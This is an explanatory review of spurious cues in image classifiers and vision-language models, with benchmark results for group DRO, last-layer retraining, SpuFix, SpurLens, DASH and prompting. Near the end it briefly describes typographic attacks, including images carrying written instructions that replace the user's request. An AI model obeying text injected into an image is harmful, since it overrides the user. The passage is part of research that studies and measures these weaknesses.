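Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. Suppose 990 images have the usual background and 10 have an unusual one. Classifier A has a loss of 0.02 on the usual images and 1.0 on the unusual ones, while B has 0.10 and 0.25. The average loss is 0.03 for A and 0.10 for B, so ordinary training favours A. Group DRO compares each classifier's highest group loss, which is 1.0 for A and 0.25 for B, so it favours B. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises that group's weight when its loss is high.

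The objective alone was not enough. Large networks can fit every training image almost perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and the loss is then close to zero in every group. Without extra measures, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds, and left it at 41.1% on the CelebA portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the cue. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong weight decay or stopped training early, so that the network could no longer fit everything, and gave small groups extra emphasis. With all settings tuned, they measured these test accuracies:

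| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so errors on them hardly lower the average.

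Simply sampling the four groups equally often achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement on both datasets, so most of the benefit came from having the group labels. The labels also didn't need to be perfect. When the researchers replaced CelebA's gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, a group DRO model still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% for a similar model with the right labels.

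Group DRO needs some images in each group. If no training image shows a feeder without a hummingbird, that group contributes nothing to the objective, and labeling the other images carefully doesn't change that.

### With a small balanced set

Labelling a whole training set takes a lot of work, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needed group labels only for a small validation set. They trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a subset with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so in the formula for a logit, only the weights w_kj changed, not the features φ_j(x).

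This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset.

The networks must already have learned features of the birds, or a new last layer could not have used them. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background scored 73.8% in the worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. A network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird scored 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. Both networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the backgrounds so much weight that they misclassified some birds they could otherwise identify.

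These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core features before they saw Waterbirds. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on pairs of small images, with a handwritten digit as the cue. They could usually recover the core feature from the last layer, even when the cue was perfectly reliable. But when the digits were paired with photographs of cars and trucks, one of the tests that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, the core feature was easy to recover only if the digit was wrong in at least 1% of training images.

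A harder test suggests that the success of retraining only the last layer depends heavily on pre-training. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted cues that each matched the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the whole network on images with randomised cues raised it to 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer raised it to just 19.0%, because the network had not learned the animals well enough for a new last layer to help much. On a version of Waterbirds, with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer did almost as well as retraining everything (95.7% against 98.2%).

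The cue outweighing the core features is therefore a good explanation for many pre-trained networks, but not all. Even for those networks, the balanced set has to include images in which the cue misleads, and someone has to identify those images.

### With a cue located inside the network

SpuFix, a method from Neuhaus and colleagues, needs no new labels or training once a person has identified the cue. It uses their division of a logit into components, where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l. If S_k is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class k, the corrected logit is

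f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

It subtracts positive contributions and leaves negative ones alone. In the invented "hummingbird" class with two neurons, the first component represents the feeder:

| Photograph | Feeder component, α₁ | Original logit | Corrected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | +3.5 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Bird, no feeder | −3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Feeder alone | +1.4 | 8.4 | 7.0 |

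If the logit for "vase" is 7.5 in the picture of the feeder alone, the subtraction changes the answer from "hummingbird" to "vase". But the feeder alone still scores higher for "hummingbird" than the bird without a feeder, because the subtraction removes only what exceeds the class average and leaves whatever feeders contribute to that average.

SpuFix raised the robust ResNet50's mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763, out of a possible 1. The components that SpuFix uses also guided the choice of these pictures, which may favour the method. On the 30 photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected without using a network, false positives fell from 21 to 7.

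Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Cropping often removes the labelled object, such as the balance beam or the puck, from the test pictures, so some of the lost correct answers had depended on cues. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign that the correction is working.

To apply SpuFix to another network, the researchers look for a matching direction in that network's last layer. For each cue, they choose the direction along which the training images of the class vary most closely with α_l, and then remove its positive contribution. The improvements are much smaller:

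| Network | Original mean AUC | With SpuFix | Share of the distance to 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| EVA-G CLIP | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |

Strong networks have less room to improve, but the last column shows that this isn't the whole reason. A single matched direction probably captures only part of how another network represents the cue. People also identified the cues by looking at the robust network, and a newer network may rely on cues that nobody has listed.

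### Without any cue labels

Other methods try to infer the groups from a network's mistakes. The idea is that a briefly trained network will rely on an easy cue and misclassify the images where the cue misleads. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a first network briefly, collected the training images it got wrong, and then trained a second network in which those images counted several times. Their method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over two image tasks and two text tasks.

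Liu and colleagues' method still used group labels, though only on a validation set, to choose how long to train the first network and how heavily to count its mistakes. The training length is critical because a network trained for too long makes no mistakes on the training images, which leaves the second stage with nothing to emphasise. They found the validation labels essential for their own method and for related ones.

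Later work has reduced this dependence without clearly ending it:

- *Just Mix Once* (2022) reports a version with no group labels at all, which scored about 5% lower on bird photographs than Just Train Twice with labelled validation data.
- *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) did better than earlier methods when tuned on average accuracy, but not as well as when tuned on worst-group accuracy.
- *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) retrains the last layer without group labels, but needs a labelled validation set for its best results.
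- *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces the missing labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. It sorts validation images by their true label and the biased prediction, and averages accuracy over the combinations.

The last approach avoids manual labels, but it depends on the biased classifier having learned the right cue. Because these methods generally rely on labelled validation data, Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a developer who has such data should train on it, not just use it to choose settings.

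Alavi also cites a proof that two different causal processes can produce identical training data yet differ in which feature will remain reliable. If hummingbirds and feeders always appeared together, no method could tell from the images and labels alone which of them the label referred to. Real hummingbird pictures often lack a feeder, which helps, but group DRO and methods that use the classifier's mistakes still need some pictures of feeders without birds.

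### Suppressing one cue can expose another

Waterbirds has one planted cue, while UrbanCars, a dataset introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), has two. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or rural background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of those images.

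The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading, compared with images distributed like the training set. For group DRO, they tried giving the method labels for one cue or both:

| Cue labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | about 15 points | about 11 points | about 69 points |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
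| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for the background alone, the loss from a misleading background fell from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from a misleading object rose from 11.3 to 26.9. Last-layer retraining had a milder version of the same problem, raising the loss from a misleading object to 13.6 points.

Methods that infer groups from a network's mistakes can also reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on another. When the first network in Just Train Twice trained for one pass through the data, the final network's accuracy fell 8.1 points with a misleading background and 13.3 with a misleading object. After two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the first network learns the cues. After one pass its answers mostly followed the background, and after two they followed the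 object about as closely, so its mistakes at any one point in training reveal one cue better than the other.

It is tempting to conclude that the network switched from one cue to the other. Alavi's analysis of a simplified linear classifier shows that the same results can occur without any such switch. Suppose the car contributes 2 points towards the correct answer. The background contributes 3 points for or against it, and the object 2.5. A total above zero gives the correct label:

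| Picture | Total with both cues | Total after removing the background's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Object misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The object's influence is 2.5 points in both columns. Pictures with a misleading object were classified correctly at first only because the background outweighed the object, so they are misclassified once the background's influence is removed. The worst total still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing a cue never makes the worst group less accurate, though it can harm other groups.

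Alavi found the same pattern in photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points from less than 0.1%. They then retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures and, separately, altered backgrounds, to weaken those cues. Adding the watermark had raised accuracy on real cartons by 30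 points before retraining, and it raised it by 36 points after either retraining. This is weaker evidence than UrbanCars, since ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class and the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

The paper's method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combines them according to which alteration a new picture most resembles. On UrbanCars it reduced the three accuracy losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But someone has to know each type of cue to design the alterations.

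Later work has not solved the problem. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known cues can lead models to use unknown ones, and that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for transformers that aims to reduce the influence of cues rather than eliminate it, and says the effects of interactions between cues are unknown.

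### Object size and position

A group defined only by its background can contain both large birds in the centre and tiny ones in a corner. Fatima and colleagues argue that existing methods overlook these differences in size and position. They tested the methods on their dataset of pasted ImageNet objects. To imitate ImageNet, they used fairly large objects on their own backgrounds in 320 of the 400 training images per class. In the hardest test images, the objects were on random backgrounds and filled between a sixteenth and a seventh of the picture.

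A pre-trained ResNet-50 named 16.5% of these objects correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 57.6%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 59.8%. Just Train Twice reached only 46.5% and also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the easy images. The paper's balanced fine-tuning, which had already helped with small objects, reached about 62%, but it requires knowing which properties to balance.

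### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to add training pictures that show the cue without the object, just as cue-only negatives removed the false positive in the linear example. For the feeder, these would be photographs of feeders without birds, labelled as something other than "hummingbird". A developer can also edit existing pictures, for instance by pasting a feeder next to a bee. Both methods require someone to suspect the feeder first.

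Alavi's method, PEEL, tries to identify suspect cues automatically. In its most automatic version, a vision-language model describes pictures that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and pictures that it classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model then lists possible cues based on the differences between the two sets of descriptions. PEEL edits each suspected cue in a set of pictures, checks whether the classifier's scores change, and, if they do, retrains the classifier on the edited pictures. PEEL could in principle find the feeder, if feeders appear more often in the hummingbird pictures that are classified confidently.

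Alavi compared PEEL with older methods in November 2026, using networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a dataset of photorealistic images with misleading backgrounds, and its harder version links several backgrounds to several classes. ShortcutProbe is a 2025 method that uses no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious | Spawrious, harder |
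|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
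| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

PEEL with exact edits has the best results on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. However, its language model chose from a short list of the benchmarks' own operations, such as swapping the background, so people had already prepared the remedy. The results were much weaker when an image generator made the edits. PEEL still did best on the harder version of Spawrious, but on CelebA it did no better than ordinary training. Some older methods also score lower here than in their original papers, probably because Alavi used one optimiser and the final pass of training for all of them.

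Generated counterexamples can fail to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that PEEL accepted actually switched the background. Counterexamples can also change the object but keep its old label, which teaches the network to ignore the object. To measure this second effect, Alavi replaced birds with birds of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures. When the background was randomised but the watermark was left as a cue, these replacements lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

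Correct counterexamples for one cue also do not protect a classifier against another. In a further test with cats and dogs, Alavi planted eight cues and randomised four of them in the training pictures. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

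## Do vision-language models also see objects that are not there?

A vision-language model answers questions about images in text. Its vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model uses along with the question to produce the answer. If someone shows it a feeder and asks "Can you see a hummingbird in this image?", it can answer "no". An ImageNet classifier can't, because it has to choose from its list of labels. False positives seem to be rarer when the model can answer "no", but cues still produce them, so the limited list of labels is not their only cause.

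### How much a cue raises the error rate

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, compared false positives on images with and without a suspected cue. Their method finds the cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of the target object. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out anything that is part of the object or hard to detect.
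2. OWLv2, a program that locates objects from a written name, scores every image for each proposed cue. The images all come from outside the target class.
3. For each cue, the method selects the images with the highest and lowest scores, 50 of each for ImageNet.
4. The vision-language model answers three versions of the yes-or-no question about each image. The share of "yes" answers is the false positive rate.
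5. The method keeps the cue with the largest difference between the two sets of images.

The researchers applied this to the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. These are the average false positive rates, including results for Qwen3.5 from a 2026 revision:

| Model | ImageNet classes, with cue | ImageNet classes, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
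|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

On the ImageNet classes, the cue multiplied the rate by about 26 for GPT-4o-mini and by about 10 for Qwen3.5. These are averages, and the effect varied widely between objects. For "hummingbird", the strongest cue, a petal, raised LLaVA's rate by 32.7 points, but no cue raised GPT-4o-mini's. When the question was whether a picture showed any bird, LLaVA's strongest cue was a feeder, which raised its rate by 18.3 points.

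Some of the answers counted as errors on ImageNet are probably correct. Each photograph has only one label, so one labelled as something else can still show a pole. The strongest cue for "pole" was a street, which raised GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate by 52 points. The strongest cue for "academic gown" and "graduation cap" was a diploma, which raised the rate by 25 and 30 points respectively, and graduates often wear both. These three classes account for about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's average increase. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three COCO classes because of unlabelled objects, but kept all 100 ImageNet classes.

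Keeping only the strongest cue also exaggerates the difference. In a parallel test of how often models miss an object when its usual cue is absent, the strongest cues made a difference of 6.7 to 17.7 points on the ImageNet classes, but the largest difference among 16 random rankings of the same images was 5.0 to 9.4 points. The researchers don't report this baseline for false positives.

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet avoid both problems, because people checked that the object was absent and no vision-language model helped choose them. On these photographs, Hosseini and colleagues measured false positive rates of 3.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.5% to 12.5% for Qwen2-VL, Llama and LLaVA, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% to 2.2% on random ImageNet pictures. The cues therefore cause errors in vision-language models, but far fewer than in ImageNet classifiers, for which MaungMaung and colleagues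 measured rates of 33% to 100% on six of the same classes. This comparison is rough, since Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs because they fooled classifiers.

The errors also occur without a yes-or-no question. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO images in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of images with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### Searching billions of photographs

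SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 thinks of. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, also searched for less obvious ones, using ReLAION-5B, a collection of roughly five billion web images. They began with two kinds of query. For the first, a language model wrote 50 descriptions per object of scenes that might mislead a vision-language model, without mentioning the object or its parts. For the second, they started from the same descriptions but used a diffusion model to turn them into pictures, and optimised the inputs C of the diffusion model to minimise

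L(C) = −log p("Yes" | image) − log(1 − p_det(object | image))

The first term is small when the vision-language model is likely to answer "yes", and the second is small when OWLv2 gives the object a low detection score. For example, a picture with a 90% probability of "yes" and a detection score of 0.1 has a loss of about 0.2. A picture that shows the object might have a 99% probability of "yes" and a detection score of 0.95, which gives a loss of about 3. The optimisation therefore favours pictures that mislead the model over pictures of the object.

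Each query retrieved 20 real images. The researchers kept the images where the model answered "yes" and the detector's score was at most 0.1, then looked up 50 similar images for each to see whether the error recurred. They grouped similar errors into clusters.

The search covered 380 objects and three models (PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT) and produced over 19,000 clusters, with about 950,000 images in total. These totals combine results from all three models and both kinds of query, so they may count some photographs more than once. Because the search deliberately looked for failures, the totals can't show how often a model would make these errors in normal use.

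Many cues found with written descriptions were unsurprising, such as water cannons for "fireboat" and sheet music for "cello". One version of LLaVA-NeXT detected a "dumbbell" in pictures of colourful exercise balls. The optimised pictures led to stranger errors, with PaliGemma reporting a leopard in photographs of beads, an apple in photographs of colourful wellington boots and a sausage in photographs of baobab trees. The query behind the leopard error began as a description of cracks in a rock, and the beads appeared during optimisation.

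Some of these errors may come from language. "Leopard beads" exist, although the beads in the photographs did not have that pattern. PaliGemma also falsely detected a ptarmigan, a kind of bird, in pictures of mountains, and several peaks are named after the bird. Augustin and colleagues suggest that such names might have created the association. If so, a cue can come from a name it shares with the object in captions, even if the two don't appear together in images.

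The researchers manually checked ten images per object from PaliGemma's optimised queries. Of these, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the apparent false positives were real errors. They also checked PaliGemma's 137 apparent false positives on POPE, a popular benchmark based on COCO, and found that 25.5% contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous.

### Do the errors transfer to other models?

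Augustin and colleagues also showed the images to models that had played no part in finding them. This table gives the average share that produced a false positive, and how often each model correctly answered "yes" to pictures of the object:

| Model | False positives on images found with other models | Correct "yes" when the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
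| Prismatic, SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Llama 3.0 | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights in the language model | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights in the language model | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 80% |

The second column matters because a model could avoid false positives simply by answering "no" more often. Qwen2-VL recognised more objects than LLaVA-NeXT and still made fewer of these errors, so it was better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. Using a language model ten times as large made almost no difference.

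For a harder test, called DASH-B, the researchers collected images that had misled both Llama 3.2 and the larger Qwen2-VL. They kept 1,341 images, covering 70 objects, after two people confirmed that the object was absent. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" to 76.7% of them. The 3-billion-weight version of PaliGemma 2 did so for 40.9%, although it had scored 97.3% on POPE's negative images. Model size was again a poor predictor of accuracy. InternVL2.5 answered 57.3% correctly with 26 billion weights and 50.3% with 78 billion. These scores measure performance on difficult cases, since the images were selected for having fooled two strong models.

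### The vision encoder and the language model

A false "yes" could come from the vision encoder or the language model. To study the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the outputs of Qwen2-VL's encoder over each image and trained a linear classifier on these averages for each of the 15 Hard ImageNet classes. These classifiers also recognised objects better when the usual cues were present. The difference was about as large on average as for the full model, roughly six points in some versions of the test.

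This suggests that the encoder already carries the bias, but the evidence about false positives is indirect because the test measured missed objects. The per-class differences in the encoder also correlated only loosely with those in the full model (0.25, or 0.48 for ranks). The appendix calls the encoder both "largely responsible" and "partially responsible", and the correlations fit the weaker claim better.

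The DASH experiments test false positives directly and suggest that both the image encoder and the language model matter. The two Prismatic models, which have the same language model but different encoders, had error rates of 60% and 43%. The LLaVA-NeXT models have the same encoder but different language models. The version with Vicuna answered "yes" to 49% of the images that written queries had found for PaliGemma, compared with 31% for the version with Mistral and 26% for the one with Llama. Part of that difference reflects the Vicuna version's general tendency to answer "yes", since it also did so more often when the object was present.

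Some false positives occur without any visual cue. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models a completely black image and asked about the Spurious ImageNet objects. With the plain questions, Llama answered "yes" 7.0% of the time and Qwen2-VL 3.3%, while LLaVA never did.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that five models with different designs share a similar internal pathway for false "yes" answers about objects. Suppressing parts of this pathway removed up to 76% of these errors and lowered accuracy by at most two points. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) studied questions about attributes, such as an object's colour or material. Across 10,791 questions whose correct answer was "no", the signal from the image explained individual errors better than the model's bias when it had no image. This supports a visual origin for errors about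 attributes, but the evidence does not extend to errors about whole objects.

### Can a better prompt prevent the error?

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model can receive a warning about the cue in words. Hosseini and colleagues tested several prompts on Spurious ImageNet. Each cell gives the false positive rate with the cue, followed by the rate without it:

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
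|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% / 1.2% | 11.0% / 2.2% | 12.5% / 2.1% |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 8.6% / 1.0% | 7.5% / 1.5% | 11.0% / 1.9% |
| Describe all objects, beware of misleading backgrounds | 16.4% / 0.8% | 15.1% / 4.1% | 24.6% / 5.8% |
| Describe the main objects first, then answer | 4.0% / 0.4% | 7.6% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 0.8% |
| Warning that lists possible cues | 5.5% / 0.5% | 4.8% / 1.0% | 11.1% / 1.6% |
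| Warning that names the strongest cue | 4.8% / 0.8% | 10.3% / 2.0% | 9.5% / 1.4% |

No prompt removed the difference, even when it named the cue. The general warning about backgrounds made the errors more common in all three models. Hosseini and colleagues rightly conclude that prompts can't solve the problem, but asking for a description first more than halved the errors of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA.

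The better prompts often made the models miss more real objects. In a separate test on Hard ImageNet pictures without the usual cue, asking for a description before the answer lowered Qwen2-VL's recognition rate from 91.9% to 82.3% and LLaVA's from 85.2% to 72.0%. The list of possible cues lowered Llama's rate from 84.7% to 63.2%.

Rewording the question had little effect on the two LLaVA-NeXT models that Augustin and colleagues had used in their search. Over 11 wordings, these models repeated the false "yes" for about 80% of the images on average. PaliGemma varied more. It answered "yes" to only 31% of its images when asked "Is OBJ in the image?" (with the object's name in place of "OBJ"), which was the wording used in its training. When asked "Can a OBJ be seen in the image?", it answered "yes" to about 87%. Training had evidently helped PaliGemma avoid many of these errors, but the improvement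 did not carry over to other wordings.

### Fine-tuning on the errors

Augustin and colleagues then trained PaliGemma further on images that had misled it. For each object, they used 200 of these images with the answer "no" and 400 pictures of the object with the answer "yes". Half of the DASH-B images show the object asked about, and none were used in this training. Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%.

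Most of the gain came from the misleading images, where correct answers rose from 26.4% to 45.9%. PaliGemma still gave a false "yes" to more than half of them. The size of the overall gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists PaliGemma's original accuracy as 62.0%. Scores for describing images and answering general questions about them fell slightly.

The choice of positive examples mattered too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model learned to answer "no" to more of the misleading images, but its recognition rate on Objects365, where objects are often small, fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. The researchers suspected that the positive examples had shown the objects too prominently. Replacing some of them with Objects365 pictures raised the recognition rate to 73.0% but reduced the improvement on misleading images.

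### Written words as cues

A written word can also act as a cue. In 2021, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the picture contained the word "pizza", The Decoder reported. The research paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), calls such changes typographic attacks. In another of its examples, "iPod" was written eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

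The copyright tag on the horse pictures was also text, but that classifier had only learned that the tag appeared with horses. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it can connect a written word with the class of that name. Someone can therefore cause a false positive by writing the object's name on a piece of paper, without having to discover a hidden association like the one between beads and leopards.

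CLIP has to choose among the class names it receives, which contributes to the apple error. But the weakness also affects models that answer questions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models on SCAM, a benchmark of pictures with misleading words. *QuISE* (2026) describes later attacks that place the words where they look natural in the scene, or write an instruction into the image that replaces the user's request.

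Misleading text may be easier to remove as a cue than a feeder because part of the network specialises in processing text. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect of such text in CLIP to some of the attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the image, in the second half of the vision encoder. Switching these heads off, without further training, improved results by up to 22.06% on ImageNet pictures with misleading text and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. The modified model is worse at using text in images, so the method suits tasks where reading matters less than resisting misleading text. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a medical model for diagnosing skin lesions.

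### Newer models

The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models of December 2026, which appear to have no published DASH-B scores. The revised version of SpurLens includes GPT-5, but only in the test of missed objects. In pictures of a gymnastic horizontal bar, GPT-5 recognised the bar 22.7 percentage points more often when there was also a foam pit. This shows that a stronger model is still somewhat sensitive to context, but not whether a foam pit alone would make GPT-5 report a bar.

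Newer models may not have solved the problem. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models for invented objects, invented facts and failures to follow instructions. GPT-5.2 had higher error rates than GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1. On questions about whether an object exists, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error score of 14.0, compared with 9.5 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhou and colleagues did not compare images with and without a cue, so spurious cues may account for only some of these errors.
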